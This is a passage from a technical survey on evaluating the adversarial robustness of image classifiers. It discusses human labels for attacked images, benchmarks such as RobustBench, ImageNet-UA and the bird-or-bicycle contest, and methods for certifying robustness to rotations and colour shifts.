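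For 200 disputed images, the distance rule would need about 76,000 votes, which would cost about $570 at CIFAR-10H's rate of pay or about $4,500 at SCOOTER's price per rating. Researchers could save money by collecting five votes on every image and many more only where those five disagree. But if a fifth of people see a different class, all five voters will agree about a third of the time, so this shortcut would miss many moderately ambiguous images.

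Giving credit for any accepted label is the most practical rule for counting errors, because researchers need only find out whether people accept the classifier's answer. They must ask about the attacked image, because Beyer and colleagues' labels describe the originals and an edit can add or remove an object. The rule is also lenient. Volkov and colleagues warn that accuracy under it is not comparable with older ImageNet figures, so they also test classifiers on crops that each contain one labelled object.

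A margin rule is better for showing that the image's class is still clear after an attack. The distance rule is worth using mainly when researchers want to know how much the attack changed people's answers.

### Agreement on attacked images

Song and colleagues published limited data on how often workers disagreed. In an appendix, they report that all five workers chose the same label for "more than 40%-50%" of the attacked images, depending on the dataset. The highest figure was about 55 per cent, for the portraits, where workers had only two classes to choose from besides "N/A".

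These figures are for images the researchers generated to fool a classifier, so they don't measure how often people disagree about ordinary digits or portraits. The figures are low for datasets with such simple labels.

Some of the images must have been much harder to recognise than others, or have shown the wrong class, because a few careless workers can't fully explain the disagreement. If every worker had an independent 87 per cent chance of choosing the intended class for every image, all five would choose it for about half the images, and a majority would choose it for about 98 per cent. In the main experiments, majorities chose it for only 84 to 91 per cent.

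### Using only unambiguous images

Many researchers avoid the problem by choosing images and classes that people find easy. Brown and colleagues' choice between birds and bicycles is an extreme case. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covered photographs from ten visually distinct ImageNet classes with geometric patterns and showed them to six people. On average, they named the right class more than 93 per cent of the time at every level of difficulty, while most models' accuracy often fell sharply. Unclear labels therefore can't explain the models' errors.

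Excluding images that people disagree about removes those near the boundary between classes, where classifiers may be most likely to fail. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* compared classifiers at different stages of training. As accuracy rose, the images that a classifier still got wrong had higher label uncertainty. A test without uncertain images would therefore miss a growing share of the errors as classifiers improved, and its results would overstate performance on the full range of images.

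It would also remove many images. Volkov and colleagues count about 37 per cent of the ImageNet test images as having several valid labels or none.

Researchers have to check images for ambiguity again after the attack, even if they chose the originals carefully. The original cat image, which 95 per cent of people recognised, would pass almost any such check, but people were nearly evenly split on the attacked version.

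Leaving out ambiguous images makes sense when the aim is to prove that a classifier makes indefensible mistakes, but less sense when the aim is to estimate how it will perform in use, because people upload ambiguous photographs too. Reporting separate results for clear and disputed images would serve both aims.

### Labels copied during training

In adversarial training, the attacked images usually keep the labels of the originals. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that some of these labels no longer fit. Suppose everyone calls the original image a cat, but only 90 per cent call the attacked version a cat. If the same happens to every training image, copying the old labels amounts to mislabelling at least 10 per cent of the training set.

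Their general result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels among N training images is at least

(average TV between assigned and true label distributions) − √( log(2/δ) / 2N ).

For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is only about 0.006, so the average distance is roughly a lower bound on the noise.

Dong and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the level of noise. Its main term is proportional to ε(1 − q), where ε is the perturbation budget and q is the average probability of the assigned class before the attack. More ambiguous originals therefore raise this limit. If every original were perfectly clear, q would be 1 and the limit would not guarantee any noise, although an attack could still make the images ambiguous, as in the cat example.

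The derivation starts with an attack on an ideal classifier whose predictions match the true label distribution. The researchers extend it to real classifiers by arguing that adversarial training brings a classifier's predictions close to that distribution. This fits the finding that changes computed from adversarially trained networks affect people's answers much more than changes computed from ordinary ones. Their argument gives little reason to expect much label noise from attacks on ordinary networks.

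The researchers use label noise to explain robust overfitting, in which a classifier becomes less resistant to attacks on new images if adversarial training continues for too long. In one experiment, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once with a budget of 16/255, then trained a classifier on them in the ordinary way. It clearly overfitted, while classifiers trained on the clean images or on images with random noise of up to 80/255 did not.

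To reduce the noise, they replaced each copied label with a mixture of that label and the predictions of an earlier adversarially trained classifier. The table shows accuracy under attack at 8/255, both at the best point in training and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Copied labels, best | Copied labels, end | Mixed labels, best | Mixed labels, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
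| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The mixed labels almost eliminated the overfitting, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Softer labels also discourage a classifier from becoming overconfident, which could reduce overfitting even if the original labels were still right. No one asked people what the attacked training images showed, so the "true" label distribution in these experiments is a model's estimate. The researchers also scored the attacked test images against their original labels, so the accuracy figures depend on those labels still being right.

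Peterson and colleagues trained classifiers on human soft labels, but their evidence that this improves robustness is mixed. After a one-step attack, accuracy was higher with soft labels than with ordinary labels for five of eight network designs, lower for two and the same for one. A stronger, multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 1 per cent with soft labels and 0 per cent with ordinary labels, although the networks trained on soft labels were less confident in their wrong answers.

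Many soft labels in adversarial training are computed rather than collected from people. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) uses a formula to move a little probability from the original class to the others. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) gives sharper labels to classes that classifiers find hard and smoother labels to easy ones, so that robustness varies less between classes. Human votes would probably be more spread out for the hard classes, at least where people confuse them too.

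Recent studies give good reasons to keep human soft labels, but they concern ordinary training. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing people's answers to a majority label makes classifiers overconfident about ambiguous images. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), training on human soft labels instead of majority labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on a set of hard or ambiguous digits. The benefit was smaller on MNIST, where the original labels were already very reliable. To use soft labels to judge attacks, researchers would need new votes on the attacked images, because a soft label copied from the original image may be just as wrong for the attacked one as a copied single class.

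## How can defences be compared when any image is allowed?

Researchers can rank defences against small pixel changes because they test each one with the same limit on the size of the changes, the same attack and the same labels. These shared conditions do not directly apply when attackers may use any image. Brown and colleagues designed an open contest to replace them, but the full contest seems never to have taken place. A 2021 competition used human judges, but it ranked attacks rather than defences. Tests with a fixed suite of attacks can be repeated, but leaving out one attack in eight can change which defence comes first.

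### How RobustBench ranks defences

RobustBench ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues fix the allowed changes in advance. They set an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and a separate L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity limit of 4/255 for ImageNet.

Nobody can try every allowed change on a large network, so researchers attack the images and count the ones that the classifier still gets right. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break some of the survivors. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look strong. To treat every entry alike, Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks. Each one tries only the images that the previous ones failed to break:

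1. a gradient search that sets its own step size and tries to lower the classifier's confidence in the right class;
2. the same search with a different target, the gap between the class scores, which rescaling the scores does not affect;
3. a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class;
4. a black-box search.

AutoAttack needs no tuning for individual classifiers. If another attack finds more errors, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy under that attack. In 2021, for example, the top CIFAR-10 entry scored 66.58 per cent under AutoAttack and 66.56 per cent under a stronger combination of attacks, a difference of about two images in 10,000. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier had reached 73.71 per cent.

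Croce and colleagues exclude from their ranking classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. These designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Excluding them keeps the ranking reliable, but it also leaves out any good defence that uses one of these designs.

*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, but notes that its leaderboard includes no ordinary classifiers, so readers cannot see how much accuracy on clean images each defence loses. The newest robust classifiers have narrowed this gap, but it is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

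### What fails without a budget

Without a budget, human judges have to replace the automatic check on which images are allowed, and the score itself stops working. If o(x) is the label that people give to image x, robust accuracy without a budget would be

R(f) = share of test images x for which f(x′) = o(x) for every x′ with o(x′) = o(x).

When any image is allowed, an attacker can replace one picture of a bird with any other. If the classifier gets a single picture of a bird wrong, that picture is a successful attack on every bird in the test set. With two equally common classes, R(f) can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and any classifier that makes at least one mistake in each class scores 0. That probably includes every classifier built for photographs, so the score could not rank them.

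AutoAttack also needs a norm, because its searches either limit the size of the change to an image or look for the smallest change that fools the model. Researchers could use a recolouring attack or a generator instead, but no single search covers every way of making an image. A defence might then rank higher only because the chosen attack was poorly suited to breaking it.

People have to label new images for each defence, because a white-box attacker makes different images for each classifier. The cost is manageable, since if a classifier gets 3,000 attacked images wrong, collecting five answers for each would cost about $110 at CIFAR-10H's rate of pay. Keeping the labels consistent is harder, because a different panel of people may judge next year's defence.

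### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues asked whether a classifier ever makes a confident mistake, instead of measuring its accuracy under attack. They chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart in any picture, ordinary classifiers can sort clean photographs of them perfectly, and the task is hard to program by hand. The photographs came from OpenImages, a public collection. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the dataset has 30,000 images.

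Brown and colleagues planned the contest as follows:

1. A team submits a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the code and the trained network.
2. The classifier has to pass a test on clean photographs that the organisers keep private. It may abstain on at most 20 per cent of them. It must also withstand every attack that anyone has already submitted.
3. A review board chooses promising defences and offers a small prize for breaking each one. A team can also put up the prize for its own defence.
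4. Attackers send in pictures of birds and bicycles. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, mention new photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generators.
5. At the end of each week, the organisers publish the pictures and send them to human judges. If the judges all see a bicycle and the classifier answered "bird", the defence is broken unless the defender wins an appeal.
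6. The first defence to last 90 days unbroken wins half of the prize pool. The other half is for attackers.

The paper gives two versions of the test on clean photographs. The main text requires 80 per cent accuracy, while an appendix requires perfect accuracy on 80 per cent of the images. A classifier that confidently mislabelled a fifth of ordinary photographs could enter under the main text's wording, but attackers could break it at once by submitting one of the photographs it mislabelled.

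The contest replaces AutoAttack with people who earn money for finding mistakes. This suits a setting where any image is allowed, because attackers can invent methods that the organisers never thought of. But the result depends on how hard people try. A defence could last 90 days because it is good, or because the prize was too small to attract skilled attackers. Brown and colleagues had not yet set the prize amounts.

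Researchers also learn little from the contest about the defences that lose. A defence first fooled by a strange photograph in week twelve may be much better than one fooled within an hour, but both count as broken. Brown and colleagues considered smaller prizes for defences that survived part of the 90 days, which would have given a rough ranking.

A classifier could also win by abstaining on every unusual-looking picture, since only the test on clean photographs limits how often it can abstain. A winner might therefore be unable to identify birds in such pictures. Brown and colleagues accept this strategy because they want classifiers to detect when their predictions are uncertain.

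### The warm-up

Before offering prizes, the organisers held a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first, SPSA, changed pixels within an L-infinity budget. The second, the Boundary attack, searched for changes with a small L2 norm. The third tried rotations and shifts from a grid.

Brown and colleagues showed that a useless defence could stop both pixel attacks. It adds a little random noise to each image (standard deviation 0.05), then outputs a probability of exactly 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other.

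- SPSA makes small changes to an image and observes how the probabilities respond. If a change lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.70 to 0.69, the attack has found a useful direction. When the output is 1 both times, it learns nothing.
- The Boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions and moves along the border between "bird" and "bicycle". The noise shifts this border slightly each time the classifier runs, so the attack can't follow it.

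An attacker with the code could remove both tricks and attack the underlying network directly. The defence does not help against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries every combination on the grid. RobustBench's rules exclude this defence both because it has zero gradients and because it uses randomness.

The project's scoreboard lists these results for the bird-or-bicycle task. Each figure is the percentage of answers that were correct when the classifier answered for 80 per cent of the images.

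| Classifier | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100.0 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Defences went from almost no resistance against the pixel attacks to a perfect score in about fifteen months. The developers of LLR_ADV_TRAIN, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, knew exactly which attacks it would face, so its perfect score does not show that it would have survived the real contest.

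"Theoretically Principled Trade-off" also shows the results of an attack on a bird-or-bicycle classifier trained with TRADES. The altered bicycles took on obvious features of birds, and the altered birds took on features of bicycles, but the classifier still labelled them correctly. In the full contest, the judges might well have rejected such pictures as ambiguous. Attackers would have needed other methods against a classifier like this one.

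In April 2020, Brown and colleagues announced on the project's page that they were checking Qin and Uesato's claim to have solved the warm-up and preparing to launch the full contest. The page lists no results from that contest. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the last change to the code to 17 September 2020, and the project's repository still showed that date in December 2025. The organisers appear to have let the project lapse without announcing a cancellation.

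### A competition for attackers

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a contest in which about a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The organisers chose the classifiers and the teams competed to fool them, so the results rank attacks rather than defences.

The organisers picked 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target classifiers labelled correctly, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. A program scored the first two stages with the formula

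score = 100 × F × √(1 − min(D, 200)/200) × √(1 − 2(L − 0.2)).

F is the fooling rate, and D is the Fréchet distance between the original and altered collections of images. L is LPIPS, which measures how much an altered image differs from its original in a neural network's internal features. LPIPS values below 0.2 count as 0.2, and values above 0.7 count as 0.7. An attack with a fooling rate of 90 per cent, a Fréchet distance of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.45 would score about 55.

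The score is zero when LPIPS reaches 0.7, however many images fool the classifier. The organisers added the LPIPS term to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online. It limits how much an image can change, though less strictly than a norm bound, and rules out the freely chosen photographs that Brown and colleagues wanted to allow.

Twenty teams reached the final, ten on their machine scores and ten that experts chose from the teams ranked below them. The organisers ran each team's method on 5,000 photographs that the teams had not seen. For each altered image that fooled the classifier, five people compared it with its original. If a majority thought its meaning had changed, it earned nothing. Otherwise, it earned its average quality rating divided by five, so a perfect image was worth one point. (The paper numbers the best quality level 1 and the worst 5, but the formula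 only makes sense if the organisers reversed that scale.)

| Team | Fooling rate, second stage | Machine score, second stage | Human score, final (out of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv had the fourth-best machine score of these five teams but came second with the human judges. In the final, Advers fooled the classifier on 95.5 per cent of the photographs and fangzheng00 on only 78.4 per cent, yet they finished almost level. Advers averaged 0.38 points per fooling image and fangzheng00 averaged 0.46. A ranking by fooling rate would have put them far apart. Fazlija and colleagues also found that fooling rate was a poor guide to how well an attack escapes notice.

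Chen and colleagues say that GoodAdv came second because most of its images looked good, but the winning team's figures suggest that its success rate may have mattered more. They give AdvRandom an average of 2.85 out of 5 per fooling image and the runner-up 2.3. If GoodAdv averaged no more than 2.3, it must have fooled the classifier on about nine-tenths of the photographs to reach 2,114 points.

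Three of the five teams used ordinary pixel noise within an L-infinity budget, although the rules did not require one. Advers tried several other methods first but settled on noise because it got a higher machine score. For each image, AdvRandom worked up a list of budgets from 4 to 64 steps and stopped when a group of test networks gave the right class a probability below 1 per cent, so images that were easy to attack stayed relatively clean. The competition therefore did little to test the large, visible changes its organisers said they wanted to explore.

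Chen and colleagues planned to turn the teams' methods into a benchmark for defences. Such a benchmark would still need human judges for each new defence unless it reused images made to fool other classifiers, which are usually weaker attacks.

### Many fixed attacks instead of any image

A test suite avoids some of these problems by using several attacks, each with its own limit. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called ImageNet-UA. It contains six attacks that developers are not meant to train on. One adds snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction to confuse the classifier. The others add fog, overlay a noise pattern, warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or change pixels directly within a limit on the total change (the L1 norm).

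Because the attacks differ in strength, Kang and colleagues compare each defence with classifiers trained against the same attack. For attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆,

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ).

Acc is the defence's accuracy under attack A, and ATA is the best accuracy the researchers achieved by training against A. If a defence's six accuracies add up to 200 and the six ATA values add up to 400, its UAR is 50. The overall score is the average UAR over the six attacks.

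The researchers used this score to test adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows how training with larger L-infinity budgets affected a classifier.

| L-infinity budget in training | UAR against L-infinity attacks | Average UAR against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

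Raising the perturbation limit in L-infinity training from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the average for the other attacks by almost five. A benchmark that tested only L-infinity attacks would have shown steady progress. Training with L2 attacks did better, averaging up to 50.7 across the suite. Adding L-infinity attacks to L2 training doubled the computation and raised the best average only to 50.9.

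In the 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks and based the main score on eight of them. Each attack has adjustable numbers, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and a limit on how much they can change. A gradient search finds the most damaging values within that limit. The score, called UA2, is the classifier's average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength.

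The choice of attacks strongly affects the ranking. This table uses the published accuracies for four classifiers, with the average recalculated without Kaleidoscope, an attack that overlays coloured polygons. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | L-infinity, 4/255 | Average, eight attacks | Average without Kaleidoscope | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 14.2 |
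| ViT-base, adversarially trained | 57.1 | 25.8 | 28.3 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarially trained | 58.0 | 22.3 | 25.2 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 0.0 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

DINOv2 has the best average over all eight attacks but falls to third without Kaleidoscope. ConvNeXt-base comes first under the L-infinity attack and third on the full suite. Polygons count for an eighth of a defence's score and recolouring, which SCOOTER used in three of its attacks, does not count at all, with no obvious reason for either choice.

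An average can also obscure the fact that one attack always succeeds. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 19.2 per cent overall but 0 per cent against the JPEG attack, so an attacker who could choose the method would always succeed. RobustBench avoids this problem by counting an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all four parts of AutoAttack. A suite could use the same rule, and its score would then be at most the figure in the last column.

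Results also depend on the size of the changes. Kang and colleagues found that a classifier trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist small warps but not large ones. They capped each attack at the size where it either reduced a specially trained classifier's accuracy below 25 per cent or began to confuse people. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check that medium-strength attacks preserve the image's meaning.

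Checking the labels once for a whole suite takes much less work than checking them for every defence, but the search produces different images for each classifier. A snow attack may have to hide more of the bird to fool a very robust classifier than to fool a weak one. Researchers should therefore recheck a sample whenever a new defence scores much better than the old ones.

### Should a robustness claim name its threat model?

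*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, says researchers should state the threat model a defence is meant to withstand. Without one, nobody can say what would disprove the claim that the defence works. Croce and colleagues report that Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks instead of taking the worst case, for testing defences under threat models they were not trained for, and for allowing excessively large changes.

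The first two criticisms also apply to ImageNet-UA, whose designers deliberately test defences on unfamiliar attacks. Kang and colleagues argue that real attackers do not limit themselves to the attacks a developer prepared for. Advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation. Defences against pixel noise also do not reliably stop other attacks. In *Natural Color Fool* (2022), 60.1 per cent of the recoloured images fooled a classifier with a defence that removes noise from its internal features. The researchers suspect that the defence failed because recolouring adds little of the fine-grained noise that the defence was designed to remove. Several defences that process the image before classifying it made the attack more successful.

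The two camps also seem to disagree about whether resistance to small changes is necessary. Croce and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, while Kaufmann and colleagues say that a classifier can do well against unforeseen attacks without it. A definition from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) helps to explain the difference. It treats a threat model as a function N that gives, for each image x, the set N(x) of images that the attacker may use instead. The expected loss under attack is

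L_N(f) = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ],

where ℓ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is for an image of class y. An unforeseen attacker has a larger set than the developer planned for, one that includes all of the original set and more.

Giving an attacker more images to choose from can never make the attack weaker. A classifier that fails on every image under small pixel changes must therefore also fail on every image when the attacker can use any change, including those. Croce and colleagues are right in this sense. ConvNeXt-V2-large can score 0 per cent against L-infinity attacks and 19.2 per cent on ImageNet-UA only because the suite replaces small pixel changes with other attacks rather than testing both. Kaufmann and colleagues' result measures performance on their suite and does not show that a classifier can withstand attackers who are free to use small changes.

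A threat model can be precise without limiting the attacker to small changes to an image. In the one stated by Brown and colleagues, who included Carlini, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may use any picture that all the judges recognise as a bird or a bicycle. However, they had no way to measure performance under this threat model without holding the contest. The case for stating threat models is therefore sound, but so is the complaint that researchers usually state the ones that are easiest to test.

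A developer choosing between defences would benefit most from separate results for each attack, with the worst result shown beside any average, and human checks of the images that caused errors. A developer who expects recoloured images could then give more weight to colour attacks. The claim "robust to unrestricted attacks" would still need a list of the attacks the defence withstood, or the length of time paid attackers had failed to break it.

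## Can robustness be certified for rotations, colour shifts and similar changes?

Researchers can prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every rotation, colour shift or similar change within a chosen range. They succeed for most small images, but for far fewer large photographs when the change moves pixels around. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified 70.0 per cent of a sample of ImageNet photographs for brightness shifts of up to 40 per cent, but only 30.4 per cent for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Researchers choose the range, and the proof does not show whether people would still give the image its original label at the far end of it.

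### What a certificate proves

A parameterised transformation φ(x, a) changes an image x by an amount a, such as an angle or a brightness shift. For a classifier h and a range S, a certificate proves that

h(φ(x, a)) = h(x) for every a in S.

The attacker may choose any value in the range but may not change the image in any other way.

A certificate for an Lp budget is a poor substitute for one that covers these changes directly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a photograph by 0.2 is a change more than six times the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. An L-infinity certificate for changes of 0.2 would cover the brightened photograph, but it would also have to cover every other pattern of changes up to that size, and a classifier may well fail on one of those.

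Testing many values of a is not enough either. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out that a classifier could be right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees and still fail somewhere in between. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception because there are finitely many, so a computer can try them all.

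The certificate proves that the classifier's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the classifier may still be robust on that image.

### Enclosing each pixel between two lines

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, first work out what each pixel can do over the range. They demonstrate this with one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees):

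1. They calculate the pixel's value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. They find the straight line that lies as close as possible below these five points, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
3. They check the angles in between. At φ = 0 the line gives 1.07, but no pixel value can exceed 1, so the line is not yet a lower limit for the whole range. A search puts the largest excess at 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
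4. They lower the line by the sum of these, 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.9φ, is below the pixel's true value at every angle.
5. They find an upper line in the same way.

The search in the third step has to cover every angle, so it uses a limit on how fast the excess can change. If the excess is e at the middle of an interval of width w, and changes by at most s per unit of angle, then it is at most e + sw/2 anywhere in the interval. The program keeps splitting the interval with the highest upper bound until the answer is within the tolerance.

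A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output, then carries the lines through the network. Suppose that, for φ between 0 and 1, one pixel lies between 0.8 − 0.5φ and 0.9 − 0.5φ, another lies between 0.1 + 0.5φ and 0.2 + 0.5φ, and a neuron adds them. The φ terms cancel, so the sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1. An older method kept only the smallest and largest value of each pixel, here 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7. That gives a wider range for the sum, 0.4 to 1.6, and the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

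Many neurons then replace negative values with zero. If a neuron's input z can lie between −1 and 2, its output is never above the line (2z + 2)/3 and never below 0, so the verifier can keep using straight lines as bounds. In the last layer, it uses these bounds to calculate the smallest lead the right class could have over each other class. If all these leads are positive, the classifier gives the right answer over the whole range.

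The table shows results for small networks, as percentages of the test images that each network labelled correctly before the images were changed. The random attack tried 100 changes per image.

| Dataset | Allowed changes | Broken by random attack | Certified with pixel ranges | Certified with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST | Shift of ±2 pixels each way | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
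| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Scaling ±20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±1°, scaling ±1%, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 |

Together, the proof and the attack leave 1.4 per cent of the images undecided for CIFAR-10 rotations and about 42 per cent for the combined changes in the last row, although each of those changes is tiny. Straight lines fit less closely when there are several parameters.

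Training affects the result as much as the proof method does. For two-pixel shifts on MNIST, Balunović and colleagues certified 12.0 per cent of images after ordinary training, 46.5 per cent after training on shifted digits, and 77.0 per cent after adding adversarial training against pixel changes. They suggest the gap between the lines acts like noise in the pixels, which adversarial training teaches the network to resist.

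The method is slow on larger networks. Certifying a residual network with 312,000 neurons against rotations of only ±2 degrees took almost nine minutes per CIFAR-10 image, though the proof succeeded for 91.1 per cent of the images.

### Writing the change as part of the network

Mohapatra and colleagues express the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier, so that an existing verifier can handle it. After a brightness change, for example, pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Limiting a value v to this range is the same as calculating ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and verifiers already support this operation. The only input to the longer network is the size of the change, because the photograph is fixed inside the added layers.

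When the researchers converted hue shifts into ranges of pixel values, they could certify an average shift of only about 0.4 degrees around the colour wheel for one CIFAR-10 network. The added layers raised this to 24 degrees, and splitting the range into smaller parts raised it to 108. A simple search found successful attacks at 118 degrees on average, so there was little room for improvement.

Splitting is necessary because when this kind of verifier certifies two images in one pass, it also certifies every blend of the two. Mohapatra and colleagues show two versions of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A verifier certifying both at once would have to prove that the classifier calls this 8 a 3. That proof would fail for a good classifier, which would call the image an 8. The researchers therefore certified rotations in steps of half a degree.

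With splitting, a network for German traffic signs was certified to keep its answer for rotations of up to 31.5 degrees on average, and attacks succeeded at 33.4 degrees. For the CIFAR-10 network the figures were 10.7 and 30.8 degrees, so nobody knows whether the classifier keeps its answer for most rotations between those two angles.

### Taking a vote over random changes

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly changed copies of an image, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer, so it doesn't need to follow lines through the network. Researchers first used it by adding random noise to the pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) instead randomises the transformation's parameter, so that each copy has, say, a different brightness.

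The simplest proof needs a transformation whose amounts add up:

φ(φ(x, a), b) = φ(x, a + b).

Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2, for example, has the same effect as brightening by 0.3. Let β be the random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The leading class wins at least a share pA of the copies, and no other class wins more than pB. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof asks how far an attacker can shift the brightness before another class might win:

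1. The attacker applies a change a > 0, and the classifier then applies β. By the addition rule, the total change is a + β, so the attack moves the whole bell curve by a.
2. The leading class wins for some set of total changes. The proof has to allow for the set that loses the most when the curve moves. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, this is the set of all values below a cut-off.
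3. For a starting share of pA, the cut-off is σΦ⁻¹(pA). After the attack, the leading class still has a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − a/σ).
4. A rival gains the most if it wins for all values above a cut-off. Its share can then rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + a/σ).
5. The leading class stays ahead if Φ⁻¹(pA) − a/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + a/σ.

Solving for a, and treating negative changes in the same way, gives

|a| < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

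If σ = 0.2, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.2816 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.2816, so the limit is 0.1 × 2.563, or 0.256. Brightening or darkening the image by less than about 65 of the 255 steps therefore cannot change the answer. At 0.256, the bounds on the two shares meet at 50 per cent.

If pA rose to 0.99 and pB fell to 0.01, the limit would be 0.465. Doubling σ would double the limit if pA and pB stayed the same, but the copies would vary more in brightness, so the classifier would probably give the same label to fewer of them.

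The guarantee applies only to the result of the vote, not to the network's individual predictions. It is also statistical, because researchers estimate pA and pB from a sample. Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image for transformations like this one and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of error.

The addition rule also depends on how the software stores the image. If the software cuts off values above 1, a pixel at 0.8 that goes up by 0.4 and then down by 0.4 ends at 0.6 instead of 0.8. Li and colleagues define brightness without this limit, so their proof doesn't directly cover an attacker who saves the brightened picture as an ordinary image file.

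Other changes need small adjustments. Gaussian blur follows the addition rule if a is the square of the blur's radius. A change of brightness followed by a change of contrast turns x into eᵏ(x + b). Doing this twice, with k₁ and b₁ and then with k₂ and b₂, gives

e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂).

Two successive changes of contrast and brightness are equivalent to a single change of the same type, but the first contrast change affects how much the second brightness shift contributes. Li and colleagues call such transformations "resolvable" and derive a separate condition for contrast and brightness.

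### Why rotation and scaling are harder

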